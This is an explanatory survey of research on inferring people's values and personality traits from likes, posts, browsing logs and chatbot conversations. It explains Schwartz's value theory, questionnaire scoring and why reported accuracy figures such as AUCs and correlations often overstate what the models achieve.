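# How accurately AI can infer a person's values from behavioural traces, and whether it should

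## What is inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Inferring values from behaviour means estimating what a person cares about from behavioural traces, such as likes, posts, web visits, phone logs and chat messages, instead of asking them. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, estimated sexual orientation, ethnicity, political party and personality from Facebook likes, and much later work follows their approach. Language models have since provided another method. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for about a month, then had a model fill in a values questionnaire as it predicted each of them would.

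Accurate guesses about a person's values would let an AI assistant adapt to a user without asking many questions. They would also let a campaign choose the argument most likely to persuade that user. Both uses depend on how accurate the guesses are, and the published figures are hard to compare. Most studies predict personality or party, and few predict values. Studies also report accuracy on scales that look similar but mean different things, so a score of 92% can be worthless and a correlation of 0.3 can be informative.

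### Values, traits, politics and preferences

Ines, an invented 44-year-old hospital pharmacist, most wants a life without nasty surprises, with a steady job, a paid-off flat and savings. Security is one of her values, a lasting goal that guides her in many situations. She is also talkative and gets low when she is alone for long. This is a trait, extraversion, which is a stable pattern in how she thinks, feels and acts rather than a goal she pursues. She votes for the Social Democrats, which is her political alignment. When she turned down a better-paid post last spring because the contract was temporary, she showed a preference, meaning she picked one option over another. Yun and colleagues also distinguish values from beliefs, which concern what is true, such as Ines's opinion that her hospital will close within ten years.

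A person's values can easily differ from what their personality or party suggests. Ines's brother is as talkative as she is but puts adventure well ahead of safety. Her neighbour cares about security as much as she does but votes conservative, because for him security means the police, while for Ines it means pensions. So a model that predicts her party or extraversion well may still predict her values poorly. Inferring values from preferences is no safer. Her refusal of the temporary post fits a concern for security, but it would also fit a wish to stay near her parents. Whether she would stand by the choice on reflection is a separate question.

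### Schwartz's circle of values

Most research on values, and nearly all attempts to predict them, rely on the theory of psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of cross-cultural research, found that it was the most common model of values, used in 34 articles. The theory treats values as goals that hold across situations and differ in importance from person to person. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives them from three things people everywhere must do to survive: meet their bodily needs, coordinate with others, and keep their group going.

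Other psychologists had listed values before Schwartz, but he added a structure by placing them in a circle. A person can pursue neighbouring values in the same action, while values on opposite sides conflict. GESIS, a German social science institute, gives an example in *Human Values Scale (ESS)*, its page on the European Social Survey's version of the questionnaire. A single action can often bring both power and achievement, but power and universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare, rarely go together.

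The original theory has ten values, which blend into one another like colours on a colour wheel, so researchers can divide the circle into more or fewer values. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into nineteen. The table follows the order of the circle, so its last row is adjacent to its first.

| Value | Goal | Narrower values in the refined version |
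|---|---|---|
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | (unchanged) |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | (unchanged) |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | (unchanged) |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Tolerance; concern; nature |
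| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Tradition | Keeping up cultural or religious customs | (unchanged) |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Interpersonal; rules |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |

Two further values, humility and face (keeping up one's public image), complete the nineteen. Researchers who want less detail use four broad groups. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposed to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposed to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

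Schwartz's circle of values has held up fairly well. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and in the pooled data all nineteen values fell in the predicted order. Individual groups fitted less well, and Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from the pattern on one of its two dimensions. The structure offers a rough check on predicted values. Someone who prizes security probably ranks stimulation low, so a model that rates both near the top for the same person is more likely to be wrong than to have identified an unusual case.

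### How the questionnaire works

Researchers usually check a prediction against the person's own answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The current version has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. Each item is a sentence about somebody else, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The word "value" never appears. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that many people have never put their values into words but can recognise a person who resembles them.

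Scoring takes two steps. The researcher averages the three items for a value, and then subtracts the person's average over all 57 items:

centred score = mean of the value's 3 items − mean of all 57 items

Suppose Ines answers 5, 5 and 5 on personal security and averages 4.8 over the whole questionnaire. Her centred score is the difference between the two averages, 0.2. A colleague who gives fewer high marks answers 5, 4 and 5, an average of 4.67, but averages only 3.67 overall, so the colleague's centred score is 1.0. Ines gives security the higher raw rating, but by centred scores the colleague cares about it more, because it stands further above the colleague's other values. Schwartz prefers the centred score because people act on trade-offs. Nearly everyone approves of safety, but people differ in how much they will give up for it.

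Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, question the subtraction. They argue that a high average may reflect how strongly values guide a person, not only a habit of ticking high numbers. Centring also changes how values relate to traits. In a meta-analysis of 60 studies that they use as an example, the value of power had a correlation of −0.57 with agreeableness (being warm and cooperative) in studies with centred scores, but −0.25 in studies with raw scores. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Even the stronger correlation leaves about two thirds of the variation in one unexplained by the other, so a good guess at someone's agreeableness is a poor substitute for measuring their values.

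An AI model can predict raw scores well partly by detecting who tends to give high ratings on every item. Centred scores remove that advantage, leaving only the person's priorities to predict.

### From trace to prediction

*Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the four steps of inferring values from behavioural traces and measuring accuracy. First, the researchers collected the traces by recruiting 7,633 Americans and logging a month of web browsing or smartphone use for each. Second, they turned the logs into features, the numerical inputs to a statistical model, by recording how often each person visited each website or app. Third, they trained a model on four fifths of the people and used it to make predictions for the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until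 everyone had a prediction. Finally, they compared the predictions with what the participants had reported about themselves, including their answers to a version of the PVQ.

Each step loses some information. To protect privacy, Kalimeri and colleagues kept only the names of websites, so an hour on Wikipedia reading about pension funds looked the same as an hour reading about base jumping. They also split scores for each value at the median into "high" and "low", so people just above and just below the median get opposite labels even if their questionnaire answers differ by a single tick.

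Yun and colleagues used a language model to predict a participant's rating for each of the 57 items from the chat history and give reasons for it. They did not build a table of features or train a model on other people's answers. As before, they compared the predicted ratings with the participant's own.

### When 92% means nothing

The most natural way to score a prediction is by how far off it was, but a prediction can score well on this measure without distinguishing one person from another. Suppose ten people rate a value on a 1 to 6 scale, and their answers are 5, 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 5 and 5. Someone who has never met them predicts 5 for all ten. The prediction is exact for six people and one point off for four, so the mean error is 0.4, or 8% of the scale's 5-point range. That makes it 92% accurate by a common formula, 1 minus the mean error divided by the range.

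Suppose a second model predicts 4, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 4. It puts all ten people in the right order but scores each of them one point too low. The same formula gives it 80% accuracy. Anyone choosing between the two models on accuracy alone would pick the first, which uses no information about the individuals.

The item-mean baseline predicts the average answer to each question for everybody, and a method has to beat it before anyone can claim that the method predicts a particular person's answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that the baseline outperformed language models in all four datasets they examined. It is especially hard to beat for values because people agree so much about them. In the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch surveyed, the typical centred score was about 0.8 for caring about people close to oneself, the highest of the nineteen values,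 and −1.4 for dominance over others, the lowest. One can therefore safely guess that a stranger cares more about their friends than about dominating others, without knowing anything about that person.

A correlation can also make an uninformative prediction look accurate if the researcher computes it across questions. Ines's 57 answers will probably correlate with the average person's, because both are high on friendship and low on dominance. To avoid this, the researcher has to compute the correlation across people, one value at a time. Ahn and colleagues describe another test, shuffling the predictions so that each is matched to the wrong person. If the score hardly changes, it didn't depend on who the person was.

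### Correlation

Correlation, written r, measures how well predictions order people from low to high. Each person's prediction and self-report are first converted to distances from the group average for that measure, in units of its spread. The two distances are multiplied for each person, and r is the average of these products. Adding a constant to every prediction does not change r, so the second model above scores a perfect 1. The constant guess of 5 has no r because its spread is zero, and the calculation divides by the spread. The square of r is the share of the variation in self-reports that the predictions account for, which is 9% when r is 0.30.

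That share makes weak correlations look hopeless, and r itself can make them look better than they are. A more concrete translation is how often the prediction puts a person on the correct side of the median. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the answer is

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be pictured by drawing the population as a round cloud of dots on a sheet of paper. One line through the centre separates people who are above the median from those below it, and a second separates those the model places above from those it places below. The angle between the lines has cosine r, so it shrinks as the predictions improve. The model is wrong about the people in the two wedges this angle forms and right about everyone else.

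| r | Variation accounted for | Share on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 80% |

At r = 0.30, a model asked whether Ines cares about security more or less than most people do would be right six times in ten, compared with five for a coin toss. That is weak evidence for advising her about a mortgage, but it may be enough for an advertiser writing to a million people, because each error matters little and the small advantage adds up.

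### AUC

When a model predicts which group a person belongs to, studies often report the AUC ("area under the curve", also called AUROC). For a model that identifies Democrats, the AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen Democrat a higher score for being a Democrat than a randomly chosen Republican. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. Kalimeri and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.90 for gender and about 0.60 for Schwartz's values.

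According to the abstract of Kosinski and colleagues, their model "correctly discriminates" between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases, and between Democrats and Republicans in 85%. These figures are AUCs, so they don't mean that the model classified 88% of the men correctly. An AUC of 0.88 means that, given 100 pairs with one man from each group, the model would rank about 88 of the pairs correctly. Outside a study, nobody supplies such pairs. Anyone who wants to label one individual has to choose a cut-off score, and how many labels are correct then depends on the cut-off and on the size of the groups.

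If two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.88 allows about 80% correct labels at the best cut-off, and an AUC of 0.60 about 57%. Flags are less reliable when the group of interest is small. With an AUC of 0.88 and the same cut-off, a model applied to 1,000 people, of whom 50 belong to the group, would flag 40 of the 50 members and 190 of the 950 others, so only about one flag in six would be right. A model that flagged nobody would label 95% of people correctly. Kalimeri and colleagues therefore preferred the AUC to plain accuracy, since always predicting the more common label does not raise the AUC.

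### The retest ceiling

People do not repeat their own answers exactly, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which 2,058 people answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question, then measured how consistently each person differed from that average. About 61% of the variation was stable. The remaining 39% was noise that no knowledge of the person would help to predict. The highest possible squared correlation on those questions is therefore about 0.61, which corresponds to an r of 0.78. The survey covered personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, so these figures are at most a guide for values. A score averaged over several items should be more stable than a single answer.

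Some papers use a lower benchmark. Kosinski and colleagues write that their prediction of openness, the trait of being curious and imaginative, comes close to the "test-retest accuracy" of a standard personality test. That accuracy is how well a person's earlier score predicts a later one, and the earlier score is itself noisy. If two rounds of answers correlate at 0.61, a model that estimated the stable part of those answers exactly would correlate with the second round at 0.78. Matching the retest figure is impressive, but a model could still do better.

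### Self-report as a yardstick

All these measures treat questionnaire scores as the truth, but with only three items per value, some scores are unreliable. Schwartz and Cieciuch report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items for one value agree with each other, up to a maximum of 1. It averaged 0.84 for the four broad groups, 0.58 for personal security and 0.47 for humility. If errors are random, as is usually assumed, a prediction cannot correlate with a score more strongly than the square root of the score's reliability, which alpha estimates. Even a model that knew the person perfectly could therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.69 for humility, compared with 0.92 for the broad groups. If a study finds humility harder to predict than conservation, one of the broad groups, the reason may be the questionnaire rather than the model.

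Other errors in people's answers are systematic. People tend to view their own values favourably, so the PVQ's designers gave respondents four degrees of similarity to choose from and only two of dissimilarity. Yun and colleagues told their participants to answer as they were, not as they would like to be. Even so, in a blind comparison, five of the 20 judged the chart of values that the model had drawn from their chats to be more like them than the chart of their own answers. One of the five admitted misreading some of the questions. Another, who is Korean, attributed the difference to a national habit of choosing the middle of the scale. Five people is a small number, and recognising oneself in a chart is weak evidence that the chart is right, but their explanations would apply to any survey.

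When a prediction and a self-report disagree, either may be wrong. They can also agree and both be wrong, because a model trained on questionnaire answers learns to predict those answers, including the flattering ones. If people who enjoy power tend to understate this on the questionnaire, a model that predicts their answers well will understate it too, and its predictions will be scored as accurate.

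## Studies that train a model on likes, posts and phone records

Before language models could read someone's posts and fill in a questionnaire for them, researchers needed data from thousands of people who had both left behavioural traces and taken a test, to train a model to relate the two. One of the best sources was myPersonality, a Facebook app through which users took psychological tests and shared their profiles with researchers. Kosinski and colleagues drew their 58,466 American volunteers from it, but values were not among the attributes they predicted.

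### How likes become a prediction

Kosinski and colleagues arranged the likes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each of the 55,814 things people had liked, such as bands, brands and slogans. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 if not. The average person had 170 likes, so about 997 in every 1,000 cells were 0. A regression with a separate weight for every column would have had almost as many weights as there were people, and it would have fitted the quirks of those people rather than general patterns.

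The researchers therefore compressed the table M with singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table by the product of three smaller ones:

M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

Each of the 100 columns of V is a component, a list of weights showing which likes tend to occur together. Σ holds the strength of each component, and U holds each person's score on it. Suppose that people who like a certain gospel choir also tend to like a certain preacher and a page of Bible quotations. One component might give all three a high weight, and someone who had liked only the choir would still score fairly high on it. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the person's scores, for example

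predicted age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the scores and the regression chooses the other numbers to fit the data. For attributes with two groups, such as gender, a logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability. Kosinski and colleagues tested each model on people left out of the fitting, a tenth of them at a time.

The AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing black from white Americans, 0.93 for gender, 0.85 for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans and 0.82 for distinguishing Christians from Muslims. The AUCs for relationship status and for alcohol, drug and cigarette use were between 0.65 and 0.73. The lowest, 0.60, was for whether a user's parents had separated before they turned 21. Few of these predictions relied on likes that openly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but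 more common signals, such as liking Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, although the two have no obvious connection.

The model predicted personality less well. Most of this research uses the Big Five, a standard set of traits consisting of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). Predicted and self-reported scores correlated at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three. When people retook the personality test, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50. The openness prediction came close to that figure partly because the test was poor, with 20 questions for all five traits. With a retest correlation that low, a prediction could correlate with the openness scores at no more than about 0.71. For the other traits, the predictions' correlations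 were about half the retest correlations.

### Computers against friends

The best-known result in this literature comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), which studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model's predictions from Facebook likes correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, while ratings by their Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed ten likes to be more accurate than a colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes.

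A model's agreement with a questionnaire could mean only that it has learned how people fill in questionnaires. Youyou and colleagues therefore also tested how well the personality judgments predicted other things about a person, such as substance use and physical health. The computer's judgments predicted these outcomes better than the friends' judgments did, and some of them better than people's ratings of themselves. This is evidence against the questionnaire explanation, but likes can also carry information about drinking that has nothing to do with personality. Some of that information may affect a personality score built from likes and improve its predictions.

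Personality scores leave out much of the information that likes contain about a person's politics. Kalimeri and colleagues quote an AUC of 0.63 for political orientation from Youyou's study, far below Kosinski's 0.85. The likely reason is that Kosinski and colleagues predicted party directly from likes, while Youyou and colleagues used likes to judge personality and then predicted politics from the five trait scores, which are weak predictors of how someone votes.

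*Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024) pooled 534 results from 42 studies that predicted the Big Five from digital data, and found an average correlation of 0.30. It also pooled 30 samples, totalling 24,124 individuals, in which people had rated one another. The average correlations in those samples ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. On these figures, people judge personality better than computers do, which is the opposite of the main 2015 finding.

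The human results in the two works agree well enough, since 0.49 lies inside the range from 0.38 to 0.57. It is the computer's result that falls, from 0.56 to 0.30, and several differences between the studies probably contribute:

- **Data per person.** Accuracy rises with the number of likes, quickly at first and then more slowly. Half the people in Kosinski's study had 68 likes or fewer, and a study with only a few posts or likes per person will do worse with the same method.
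- **People to learn from.** Few research groups have had anything like 86,220 volunteers. With a few hundred, a model can't estimate small effects reliably.
- **The questionnaire.** A test with 100 questions contains less random error than one with 20, so the same prediction correlates with it more strongly.

Statistical corrections can make a difference as large as any of these. To estimate what a correlation would have been with an error-free questionnaire, researchers divide it by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. This raises Kosinski's openness result from 0.43 to 0.43/√0.50, or about 0.61, without any change to the model. Corrected and uncorrected figures therefore should not be ranked together. Hinds and Joinson use the symbol ρ, which by convention marks a corrected correlation. If their average of 0.30 for computers is corrected, the raw average was lower, and correction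 cannot explain why their figure is below Youyou's.

The kind of judge also matters. A Facebook friend may be a husband or someone from school whom the user has not met for ten years, and the Cambridge list shows how much harder it is for a computer to beat a spouse than a colleague. Youyou and colleagues also compared friends and the computer within one research project, while Hinds and Joinson compared averages from separate bodies of research, with different participants and tests. Hinds and Joinson's work is therefore weak evidence of whether friends or computers would be more accurate under the same conditions. It is more useful for estimating what an ordinary study achieves, while 0.56 is better read as what likes can yield when there are plenty of them and the model learns from a very large sample.

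Other syntheses fall close to the lower figure. Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality via Facebook Data Mining*, found an average correlation of 0.33 across studies of Facebook data. An earlier meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations for the five traits ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Marengo and Montag conclude that such predictions are not good enough for judgments about individuals. A correlation of 0.33 places about 61% of people on the correct side of the median, which supports their conclusion.

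### Values in what people write

Posts are as informative as likes about some parts of a person's life. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates. The correlation was as high as 0.43, which matches Kosinski's result for openness. Predicting income is different from predicting values, though, because people with the same salary can want very different things.

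Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use*, were the first to compare Schwartz's values with what people write on social media. They recruited users of the discussion site Reddit, gave them a 21-item version of the PVQ, and downloaded up to 1,000 of each user's latest posts and comments. After they removed careless answers and anyone with fewer than 100 posts, 799 people remained, with an average of more than 20,000 words each. They then counted how often each person used words from about fifty categories, such as family, anger or work, taken from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary psychologists use for such counts. The short questionnaire has only two questions for most values, and the answers to them often disagreed, so the researchers merged the ten values into the four broad groups plus hedonism.

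The associations between word use and values were plausible but weak, with no single word category correlating with any of the five values at more than 0.19. People who put conservation first wrote more about family and swore less. Those high in hedonism wrote more about leisure and less about work, and those high in self-transcendence more often used "we" and words about health and worry.

Chen and colleagues tested prediction in two ways, and the answers seem to conflict. Regressions on the word counts gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.41 with the questionnaire scores, about as good as the trait results. Classifiers that tried to tell people above the median from people below it reached AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.61. The two scales can be converted into each other. If predictions and scores follow bell curves, and the two groups are the halves above and below the median,

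AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(r/√2)

By this formula, correlations of 0.35 to 0.41 should correspond to AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69. Chen and colleagues' AUCs correspond to correlations of only 0.13 to 0.24.

The gap probably comes from how Chen and colleagues tested the predictions. They describe cross-validation, meaning tests on people the model has not yet seen, for the classifiers but not for the regressions. A regression with about fifty word categories and 799 people accounts for about 6% of the variation by chance, and loses roughly another 6 percentage points when applied to new people. The regressions accounted for 14% to 18%, so most of that could disappear. The classifiers' lower figures are more trustworthy, though they may be slightly too high because Chen and colleagues report the best of several classifiers for each value. They conclude that word use could help to rank people, for instance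 to find likely volunteers, but cannot classify an individual accurately.

Perhaps people don't mention their values much when they chat about games and politics. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by asking 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guided their lives. The participants also wrote for another six minutes about what they had done in the past week, and completed the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire in which people rate values directly. From words that tended to occur together in the essays on values, the researchers extracted 16 themes, such as religion, honesty and work.

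The themes matched the survey only loosely, even though people were writing about their values on request. Boyd and colleagues found that religious words were associated with tradition and words about honesty with benevolence, but most of the links accounted for between 1% and 4% of the variation. One participant wrote about working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive. Words from the work theme made up 4.8% of the essay, against a sample average of 1.1%, yet the participant's survey score for achievement was close to zero. Schwartz defines achievement as wanting success in other people's eyes, whereas this participant wrote about working hard to live "a healthy and normal life", and counting words doesn't capture that difference. When Boyd and colleagues applied the same themes to the status updates of 1,260 Facebook users who had taken the survey, the links were even weaker.

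Boyd and colleagues conclude that people's own words capture values better than a questionnaire does, because survey scores predicted only 6 of the 27 themes in the essays about the past week, while themes from the values essays predicted 14. But the comparison favours words. Each participant wrote both essays, and the same word-counting software scored both, so someone who likes to write about church will mention it in each. In the Facebook part, the value themes and the behaviour themes came from the same posts. The researchers removed words that appeared in both sets of themes, but a person who often writes "God" will often write "pray" as well. A fairer test would have used a record of what people did, rather than what they wrote about doing.

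### Values in browsing and phone records

Kalimeri and colleagues had data on website and app use from 5,008 people's computers and 2,625 people's phones. The most predictable values were conservation, with an AUC of 0.63, and universalism, with 0.62, only slightly above the average of about 0.60. Moral foundations, which are basic moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, were slightly more predictable, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.67. Accuracy differed little between computers and phones, or between websites and apps.

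Demographic facts were easier to predict from the same logs. When Kalimeri and colleagues divided each attribute into two groups, as they had done with values, they reached 0.71 for wealth, 0.70 for income and 0.63 for education. They also reached 0.70 for telling Democrats from Republicans. Part of the difference between party and values comes from how people were labelled. The party comparison leaves out some 2,100 independents and libertarians, whereas splitting people at the median on a value keeps those in the middle, who are the hardest to label.

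Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that people express values only on particular occasions, and more often in words than through the websites they visit. This is plausible, but the values of Chen's Reddit users were no easier to predict, even though each user wrote thousands of words. More browsing data of the same kind would probably not help much either, since accuracy among the most active users levelled off once the model had about 40 websites per person.

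These results don't prove that values leave fainter traces than personality does, because the personality models had far more data to learn from. Kosinski and colleagues had personality scores for 54,373 people, while Chen and colleagues had values scores for 799. A fair comparison would predict both from the same traces. Youyou and colleagues did try to predict Schwartz's values from likes, but they published the outcome only in their supplementary material, and Kalimeri and colleagues describe the scores as low. Even this comparison may have been unequal, since few myPersonality users seem to have taken a values survey. Boyd and colleagues found 1,260 who had taken one and had enough posts to analyse.

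### How well acquaintances judge values

People who know someone well can partly see that person's values, so privacy alone probably doesn't explain the weak predictions. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, compared people's own answers with the ratings of someone who knew them well. The typical correlation was 0.47 for the four broad groups of values, only slightly below the 0.51 for the Big Five personality traits. After correction for measurement error, both exceeded 0.65.

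The table puts the main results on one scale. It uses the conversion above for studies that report an AUC, and the formula for the share of people on the correct side of the median.

| Judgment | Source | Reported | As r | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, from likes | Youyou and colleagues | r = 0.56 | 0.56 | 69% |
| Traits, from digital data of all kinds | Hinds and Joinson | ρ = 0.30 | 0.30 | 60% |
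| Values, from Reddit posts | Chen and colleagues | AUC 0.56–0.61 | 0.13–0.24 | 54–58% |
| Values, from browsing and phones | Kalimeri and colleagues | AUC about 0.60 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Traits, by an acquaintance | Dobewall and colleagues | r = 0.51 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Values, by an acquaintance | Dobewall and colleagues | r = 0.47 | 0.47 | 66% |

People who know someone well judge that person's values about as accurately as their traits, and far more accurately than the models trained on posts or browsing. They may infer values from what they see, such as a friend turning down a better-paid job, or they may repeat what the friend has told them. A correlation between two sets of ratings cannot show which explanation is right. Richer records of behaviour might be enough for an AI system if acquaintances infer values from what they see, but if they mostly repeat what they have heard, the system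 would do best to look for places where people talk about their values.

### Other explanations, other platforms

It is also unclear what the trained models have picked up. Logs that reveal gender with an AUC of 0.90 could be predicting values only through gender and age, if values differ between men and women or between young and old. An assistant that already knew a user's age and gender would then learn little from the logs. Matz and colleagues checked for this when predicting income and found that likes and posts explained 6% to 16% of the variation beyond what demographics explained. Chen and colleagues also asked their Reddit users for demographic details but did not test whether word use added any predictive power beyond demographics.

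Friends and couples do not describe their personalities as particularly similar, possibly because people judge themselves by comparison with those around them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All*, researchers avoided this problem by training models on the likes and status updates of 295,320 people, and the similarity then appeared. The models may have corrected a bias in self-reports. But couples also go to the same concerts and like the same restaurants, which would make their predicted traits alike even if their personalities were not. Which explanation is right is unimportant for some purposes, such as later advertising experiments that used likes as a stand-in for traits, but it matters a good deal for an assistant that is supposed to act on what a user cares about.

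Chen's study excluded Reddit users with fewer than 100 posts, and Kalimeri's excluded people who had visited fewer than 30 websites, so the figures apply to people who leave plenty of traces. Kalimeri's participants also knew that an app was logging them, and may have changed their behaviour as a result.

Cross-validation does not help with any of this, because it tests a model on new people from the same platform and period. Platforms change quickly. One theme that Boyd and colleagues extracted from Facebook posts consisted of words about FarmVille, a farming game then popular on the site. What a model learned from that theme is of little use for posts written after people stopped playing.

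Silva, Lo and Lim (2020), in *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, tested how well a model works on a new population. They gave the Facebook posts of 125 students in Singapore to a commercial IBM service that predicted Schwartz's values from text. Its AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.59, and for hedonism and self-enhancement it did slightly worse than guessing. With so few students, chance can shift an AUC by about 0.10 in either direction, so the service may have been useless or done about as well as Chen's classifiers did on Reddit, but in either case it would have told a company very little about its customers in Singapore.

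Silva and colleagues blame local language, because many Singaporeans write in Singlish, a mixture of English with Chinese dialects, Malay and other languages. The researchers added thousands of Singlish words to the LIWC dictionary, included information from the students' profiles, and trained their own model, which reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.87. These would be by far the best results for values, and they are hard to believe. An AUC of 0.87 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78, well above the 0.47 that acquaintances achieve. For each value, the researchers used only the 15 most useful of about 90 word categories, and they chose the number 15 because it worked best on the same 125 students. When they used all the standard categories, the AUCs fell to between 0.44 and 0.62.

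They then applied a version of the model to 85,308 Twitter users. None of these users had answered a questionnaire, so the researchers could only check whether the predicted values formed Schwartz's circle. They did, but the researchers had designed the model to use the relationships in the circle, so this is weak evidence that it predicted any individual's values correctly. The predictions also exaggerated the relationship between conservation and self-transcendence, which are neighbours on the circle. The two correlated at 0.43 among the Twitter users, compared with 0.10 in the students' own answers.

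## Studies in which language models read a person's posts and chats

Language models can profile someone without the kind of training set that earlier studies relied on. They have learned from so much text that they can connect a complaint about noisy parties with introversion, so anyone can paste in a person's posts and ask for a profile.

### Profiles from a prompt

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, could infer the Big Five traits of 1,000 people in the myPersonality data from their Facebook posts. They split each person's latest 200 posts, about 3,400 words in total, into batches of 20, prompted the model to rate each batch from 1 to 5 on each trait, and averaged the ratings.

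The ratings correlated with the users' own questionnaire scores at an average of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. In the 2023 preprint of their study, Peters and Matz compare this with an average of 0.37 for earlier models trained specifically on Facebook posts. Prompting was therefore slightly less accurate than training, and about as accurate as the average study in Hinds and Joinson's meta-analysis. But prompting was easier, because Peters and Matz needed questionnaires only to check the ratings. Someone who just wants the profiles can skip the questionnaires, but then won't know how accurate the profiles are.

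The ratings were further from the questionnaire scores for men than for women on several traits. On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men on agreeableness and neuroticism. The models rated women higher on agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but no differently on neuroticism. They ranked men against other men about as accurately as women against other women. An employer who used these ratings to rank men and women together would favour women on conscientiousness, although the women did not describe themselves as more conscientious.

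Language models can guess facts about a person more easily than traits, as could models trained on likes. The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats* reports that in a study by ETH Zurich researchers, GPT-4 guessed such attributes from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

### What people reveal to a chatbot

A chatbot can infer personality much more accurately when it asks questions that draw it out. Peters (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot that inferred the Big Five from a conversation. When the chatbot was instructed to draw out information about personality, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.443 with self-reports. The average fell to 0.218 when the instructions put more weight on chatting naturally, and to 0.117 when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary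 helpful assistant. By the formula for the median, these correlations would place 65%, 57% and 54% of people on the correct side of the median. Participants found the first version just as natural and pleasant to talk to as the second, so users would probably not notice that they were taking a personality test.

Interviews do not always produce good results, though. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences, and concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality. The questionnaire used for comparison may have contributed to this result, because it had only ten questions for five traits. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a model that was developed with more than 3 million job interview transcripts and reached an average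 correlation of 0.37.

Peters's result for the ordinary assistant suggests that people who ask ChatGPT for recipes and help with spreadsheets reveal little in one conversation. But many of them have hundreds of conversations, some about more personal things. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, instead of prompting a large one. It sorted users into three groups for each personality trait and did better than chance for several combinations of trait and topic. Chats about relationships and personal reflection revealed the most about extraversion, with accuracy 44% above the baseline.

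This 44% is a relative gain. If the three groups were equally large, guessing would be right 33% of the time and the model 48% of the time. For comparison, predictions with a correlation of 0.30 would put about 42% of people in the correct third. Cögendez and colleagues tested many combinations, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

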